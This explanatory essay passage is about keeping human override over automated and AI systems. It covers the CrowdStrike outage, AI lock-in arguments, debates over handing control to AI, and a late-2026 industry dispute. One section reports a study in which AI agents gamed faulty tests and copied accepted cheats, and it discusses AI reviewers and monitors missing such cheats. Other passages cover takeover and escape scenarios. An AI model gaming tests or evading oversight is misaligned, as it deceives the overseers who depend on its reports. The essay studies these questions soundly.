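Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required an override in smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. These contracts must have a mechanism for safe termination or interruption, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The rule doesn't cover most financial contracts. The European Commission has proposed dropping it and relying on technical standards instead, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. EU governments agreed their position on the package on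 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the rule remains law for now.

### Many owners, one supplier

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. Its software expected 20 pieces of data, but the file made it look for a 21st, which crashed the computer. The fault crashed 8.5 million machines, including some at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. They belonged to thousands of organisations, most of them unrelated.

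CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. The owners had the authority to reject the update but never got the chance. Some had set CrowdStrike's software to delay new versions, but the setting didn't apply to this type of file.

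Counting owners is therefore a bad way to measure independence. Suppose ten hospitals each lose their computers one day in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten use a supplier that sends out a disastrous update one day in 1,000, the chance that they all fail together is at least 1 in 1,000. Dulac and colleagues describe the same problem in an aircraft that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off each one.

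Independence could also make hospitals less secure. If each chose its own security software, some would choose badly, and attackers might get into more of them. Releasing updates in stages is a precaution with fewer drawbacks. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for such files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

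### Groups of AI agents

AI agents can also depend on each other because they read and imitate one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told them not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

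Catching cheats did not fully stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one agent cheated from the start. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents said nothing, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Timing also mattered in smaller teams, where 20% of agents cheated if they were warned before the system had labelled the cheat, and 82% did if they were warned after the system had accepted it.

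The experiments don't show that every group of agents behaves like this. Most of them used a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's did, so the result may depend on the setting.

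These findings matter for plans to have AI agents check one another. If five independent reviewers each missed 20% of errors, all five would miss the same error about once in 3,000 cases. If they were copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five could miss it one time in five. Using a mixture of models would help, but not if they all learned what was acceptable from the same record. Someone also has to be able to act on a warning. Vaid describes research by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

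### Which kinds of distribution preserve an override?

| Kind of distribution | Can people stop one part? | Can people stop the whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with their own controllers and reserves | Yes | Only if the regions agree |
| Many people who can each halt one process | Yes | Yes, for that process |
| Services that depend on each other | Yes, but others may fail | Only at great cost, without fallbacks |
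| Many owners with one supplier | Perhaps too late | The supplier may be able to |
| Unchangeable smart contracts | No | Only if most operators change the software |
| AI agents with a shared record | Yes | Yes, if someone controls the record and the agents |

Spreading control among many systems best protects people's ability to override them when each part can leave the network and keep working. The people in charge of that part can then disconnect it without shutting it down. Regulators could check this by disconnecting the links one at a time, with warning, and seeing what stops working. Hospitals that look independent would all fail this test at once if they relied on the same supplier.

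However, being able to leave a system does not give people control over what all the systems do together. Fifty cities could each correct their own water controllers and still drain the river they share. They would need a common body to limit the total amount they take, as Ostrom's farmers did at their meetings, and that body would centralise control again, so somebody could take it over.

One way to reduce this danger is to give a central body only the power to stop things. Dulac and colleagues note that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, but this authority extends only to stopping it. A central body could similarly be allowed to cut the links between regions but not to run anything inside them. Gruetzemacher expects accidental losses of control to end when someone breaks the links, so this limited power might be enough for many emergencies. It would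 not contain a hostile AI that had already copied itself into every region.

Giving many people the power to stop a process also leads to more unnecessary stops. If ten sailors each have a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous landing, independently of the others, at least one will notice 99.9% of the time. But if each wrongly aborts one safe landing in 100, about 10% of safe landings will be aborted unnecessarily. That is tolerable when the pilot can fly round and try again. The same rate of unnecessary shutdowns would be unacceptable for a national grid, unless each person could disconnect only a part small enough for the rest to do without.

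## Would a world without human override last, and would it be bad?

Spain and Portugal restored their grids within a day, and Australia gave up Robodebt's income averaging after more than four years, but some researchers think a loss of control over advanced AI could last for millions of years. If they are right, the moral stakes are much higher, because nobody could learn from the mistake and try something else.

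### How a goal could outlast its makers

In "AGI and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard or impossible to change. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work that people can, would make an extreme form of it technically feasible. In outline, the argument has four steps:

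1. Regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. An AI system is digital information, so its owners could copy it exactly, goals included, and run the same system centuries later.
2. Stored information decays, but computers can find and repair the damage by comparing copies.
3. If the copies and the equipment are in many places, a fire or an earthquake in one place can't destroy the system.
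4. Foreign powers have ended many regimes, as Vietnam ended the Khmer Rouge's rule of Cambodia in 1979. A worldwide institution would have no foreign rival, and its AI soldiers would not mutiny if they shared its goals.

They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They don't predict that anyone will do this.

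Error correction is the most plausible step. Suppose software stores several copies of a billion-bit description of the goals, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, it compares the copies and resets each bit to the majority value.

| Copies | Average time between errors that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours |
| 3 | 330 years |
| 5 | 100 million years |
| 7 | 29 trillion years |

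Seven copies would therefore be plenty if the errors were independent, but they might not be. A bug in the software that compares the copies could damage all seven at once, much as one CrowdStrike file crashed millions of computers with different owners.

### What could bring it to an end?

A file is much easier to preserve than the machines that act on it. A controller could last for millions of years only if robots took over all the repairs and the supply chains behind them, or if people kept doing that work.

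The goals could also drift even if the file never changed, because later systems could interpret it differently. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but the Supreme Court didn't decide until 2005 that this rules out executing people for crimes they committed before they turned 18. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest preserving the original AI along with the file, so that later systems could restart it whenever they faced a hard choice and ask what it would want. But the original AI would need a briefing on everything that had happened since, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the answer.

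An extreme remedy would be to forbid any reasoning that might change the goals, which could mean forbidding philosophy altogether. The controller might then cope badly with problems its makers did not foresee. If engineers could separate an AI's goals from the rest of its thinking, the AI could keep learning while its goals stayed fixed, but nobody knows how to do this reliably with today's neural networks.

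Competition is a more serious obstacle, because the argument depends on a single dominant institution. If several powerful systems competed for land and energy, those that put growth ahead of their other goals might displace the rest. The result might be stable, but it wouldn't preserve anyone's original goals.

A well-built institution could also fail because of a shock that nobody has thought of. Finnveden and his co-authors think that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent opponents could interrupt such an institution. That is plausible for known dangers such as earthquakes, but unknown ones are harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk of failure was below one in a million, engineers would have to watch such systems run for a combined three million years without a failure.

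Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of that argument. He called the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and could cite only some informal notes by Riedel, a physicist. The 2022 paper is far more thorough, but it still concerns machines that nobody has built.

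These objections make it less likely that a particular set of goals would last, but they give less reason to expect that people would regain control. If a controller's goals drifted, or a rival system defeated it, people would live under different goals or a different system and still have no override. A breakdown might free them if they could survive it, which the people in Forster's story could not. In the unplanned form of the autopilot scenario, there may be no stored goals to preserve, and the economy could change direction every year without anyone being able to choose the direction.

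### Permanent, or just very hard to change?

Suppose people have the same small chance of regaining control every year. The table shows how long the loss of control would probably last.

| Yearly chance of regaining control | Even odds of lasting at least | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 90% |
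| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 years | 99.9% |

Only the last row is close to what Finnveden and his co-authors describe. A person born under any of these systems might die under it, so the systems could seem much the same to the people living under them. But the first leaves nearly all of the future open, while the last closes off a period longer than our species has existed.

The yearly chance of such a world ending would change over time. It would probably fall as people forgot how to run things, and it might rise if equipment wore out faster than machines could replace it. People could also raise it in advance by keeping manuals, tools and trained staff. If this raised the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the likely duration would be ten times shorter. Anyone who believed that any loss of control was permanent would see no point in such preparations.

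### Why give up the override?

People often use overrides badly. Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend civil liberties in an emergency. President Hindenburg did so in February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, and the Nazis used the decree to arrest their opponents. Hindenburg could not have suspended those liberties under a system that protected them and had no override.

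People also make mistakes and react slowly, and some fighter aircraft now save their pilots when this happens. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that advocates of handing over decisions to AI point to self-driving cars. They argue that if the statistics show the software is safer, people should drive much less or stop altogether. By the same reasoning, once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it take charge could be unethical.

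The largest possible benefit is peace. Two countries may both want to disarm but fail because neither trusts the other to keep its word. A controller that neither country could override might hold both to an agreement to disarm. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, or about 39% over a century. If the controller cut the yearly chance to 0.05%, the chance over a century would be about 5%.

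Scott Alexander, who imagined the battery company with no people, goes further in a 2026 essay quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026). He writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Teslo, a critic of the idea, doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, because the people judging it would be less able than the AI itself.

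Most of these benefits don't require people to give up the override completely. Britain's government handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England in 1997 because politicians were tempted to cut rates before elections. The law still lets the Treasury give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances. Making an override slow, public and embarrassing to use can prevent much of its abuse. Peace is the hardest benefit to get while keeping an override, because each country has to believe that the other can't back out.

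### Why keep it?

The philosopher John Danaher objects to rule by algorithm even when the algorithm makes good decisions. He holds that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in making it and understand how it was made. "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) starts from an older argument that if some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, those people should rule. The philosopher David Estlund replies that other citizens could reasonably refuse to accept them as experts. Danaher thinks that algorithms create the same temptation to hand over power, and that citizens may also be unable to understand how the algorithms reach their decisions.

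Danaher considers two remedies. Governments could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the better results that algorithms produce. They could instead accommodate algorithms through human reviewers, tools that help people understand the software, or closer partnerships between people and machines. Danaher doubts either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

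The demand for understanding may be too strict. Few voters have read the tax code or could explain how a central bank forecasts inflation, and most still accept both as legitimate. They can vote out the government responsible, which may matter more than following its reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of much of the automation that governments use now, but not of the autopilot scenario, where nobody the voters could dismiss would be able to change anything.

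Another objection comes from Philip Pettit's "Republicanism" (1997), which argues that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their life at will. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped but is still a slave, because the master could stop being kind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. People under a benevolent controller would be in much the same position.

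The comparison fits a single controller best. In the unplanned form there is no master, because nobody directs the systems, and living under them might be more like living with the weather, which people put up with without feeling enslaved. Unlike the weather, though, these systems were once within people's power to change.

A more practical worry is that people could not correct moral mistakes. In 1800 slavery was legal across the British Empire and much of the Americas, and hardly any women could vote. A controller built that year to preserve the values of the leading governments would have enforced both. The philosopher Evan Williams argues in "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015) that nearly every past society did something terrible without recognising it, so ours probably does too.

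A wise controller might detect such errors sooner than people would, and a real drawback of an override is that people could use it to block the correction. But if the controller is wrong, an override lets people put things right, and without one they have to hope that it corrects itself.

Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence" (2014) describes a much bleaker outcome, a society with magnificent technology but no conscious beings to benefit from it. Bostrom calls it a Disneyland without children. Such a society would be close to worthless on almost any view of ethics, but losing the override would not be enough to produce it. People would also have to die out, and the machines that replaced them would have to lack consciousness. If the machines were conscious, some people would consider the outcome acceptable. Teslo has heard people in San Francisco say that humanity could disappear so long as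 something better took its place, though this seems to be a minority view even there.

### Would a temporary handover be safer?

A time limit looks like a sensible compromise. Some writers suggest an AI guardian government with a fixed term, after which people could renew it or choose something else. (Goertzel's AI Nanny would also step down, but only in favour of another AI.)

The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for six months at most. The limit worked for centuries because senators, magistrates and soldiers outside the dictator's control could enforce it. By 44 BC Julius Caesar controlled the army, and he became dictator for life. A time limit on an AI government would also depend on people who could still enforce it when the term ended.

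They would also need to know how to take over. Suppose careers last 40 years, the operators' ages are evenly spread, and a country stops training new ones when it hands over its power grid. After ten years, three-quarters of the former operators would still be of working age. After 20 years half would be, and after 40 years none. A term of five or ten years with regular drills could therefore be reversible in practice, while a 200-year term would span five careers.

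A short handover with a real exit answers most of the objections. People could correct moral mistakes at the end of each term, and their consent would make the arrangement more legitimate. To satisfy Pettit, they would also need to be able to end it early. But the exit weakens the case for peace, because a handover that is easy to reverse can't be a completely reliable promise. A country that expected the controller to leave in ten years might secretly prepare for that day.

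### What does the public think?

Public support for giving AI political power varies with the survey question. In 2019, IE University in Madrid found that 25% of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In its 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were opposed.

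The change described in the 2021 question would have left most politicians in place, and some respondents may have been expressing their opinion of politicians more than their trust in algorithms. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a newer American poll about more drastic changes, in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies present as successes.

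| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

The surveys suggest that people are more open to giving an algorithm a seat in parliament than to letting one run the world. They don't show that opinion has turned against algorithms since 2021, because they asked different questions in different countries. Polls are directly relevant to whether people consent to a handover, and a company that handed over control against most people's wishes could hardly call the result legitimate. But polls can't settle whether a handover would be good, since most respondents have never had to think about it.

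People who work on AI safety may have quite different opinions. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of them support a handover. This estimate is one observer's impression, not a survey result.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported on the news site Axios that executives at rival companies were objecting to a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give superintelligent AI some power to make decisions. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees expected humanity to hand over authority safely and thought that in many cases it should.

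Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

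Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and slower deployment where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns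 against handing human control over to AI*).

Observers disagree about the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. Both the report and the denial could be accurate, since some employees may hold a view that their chief executive rejects.

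The executives' stated positions are close. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", as Castro reports. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Whether a company's products are any different is a fair test, and it applies to Anthropic too. Garrison Lovely argues more broadly, in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that can replace people.

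Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. He told a Harvard audience that people share this "silent consensus", as he calls it, because they feel the outcome is inevitable, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). This belief could help bring the outcome about, because people who think resistance is pointless are unlikely to maintain a fallback.

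Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but the two may be hard to keep separate. Suppose a city lets AI plan its ambulance routes, choose which buildings to inspect and draft the budget. Each is a task, and the council still votes on the results. After ten years, the council might be approving budgets that nobody at city hall could have written or can properly check. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way without anyone deciding to hand over governance.

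Mowshowitz argues that every plan he knows of for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI is unstable or worse than handing control to the AI, and that the only good alternative is not to build it. There may be a stable plan that nobody has found yet, and Mowshowitz would welcome one. But companies that promise human control while building superintelligence should be able to explain how people would stay in control.
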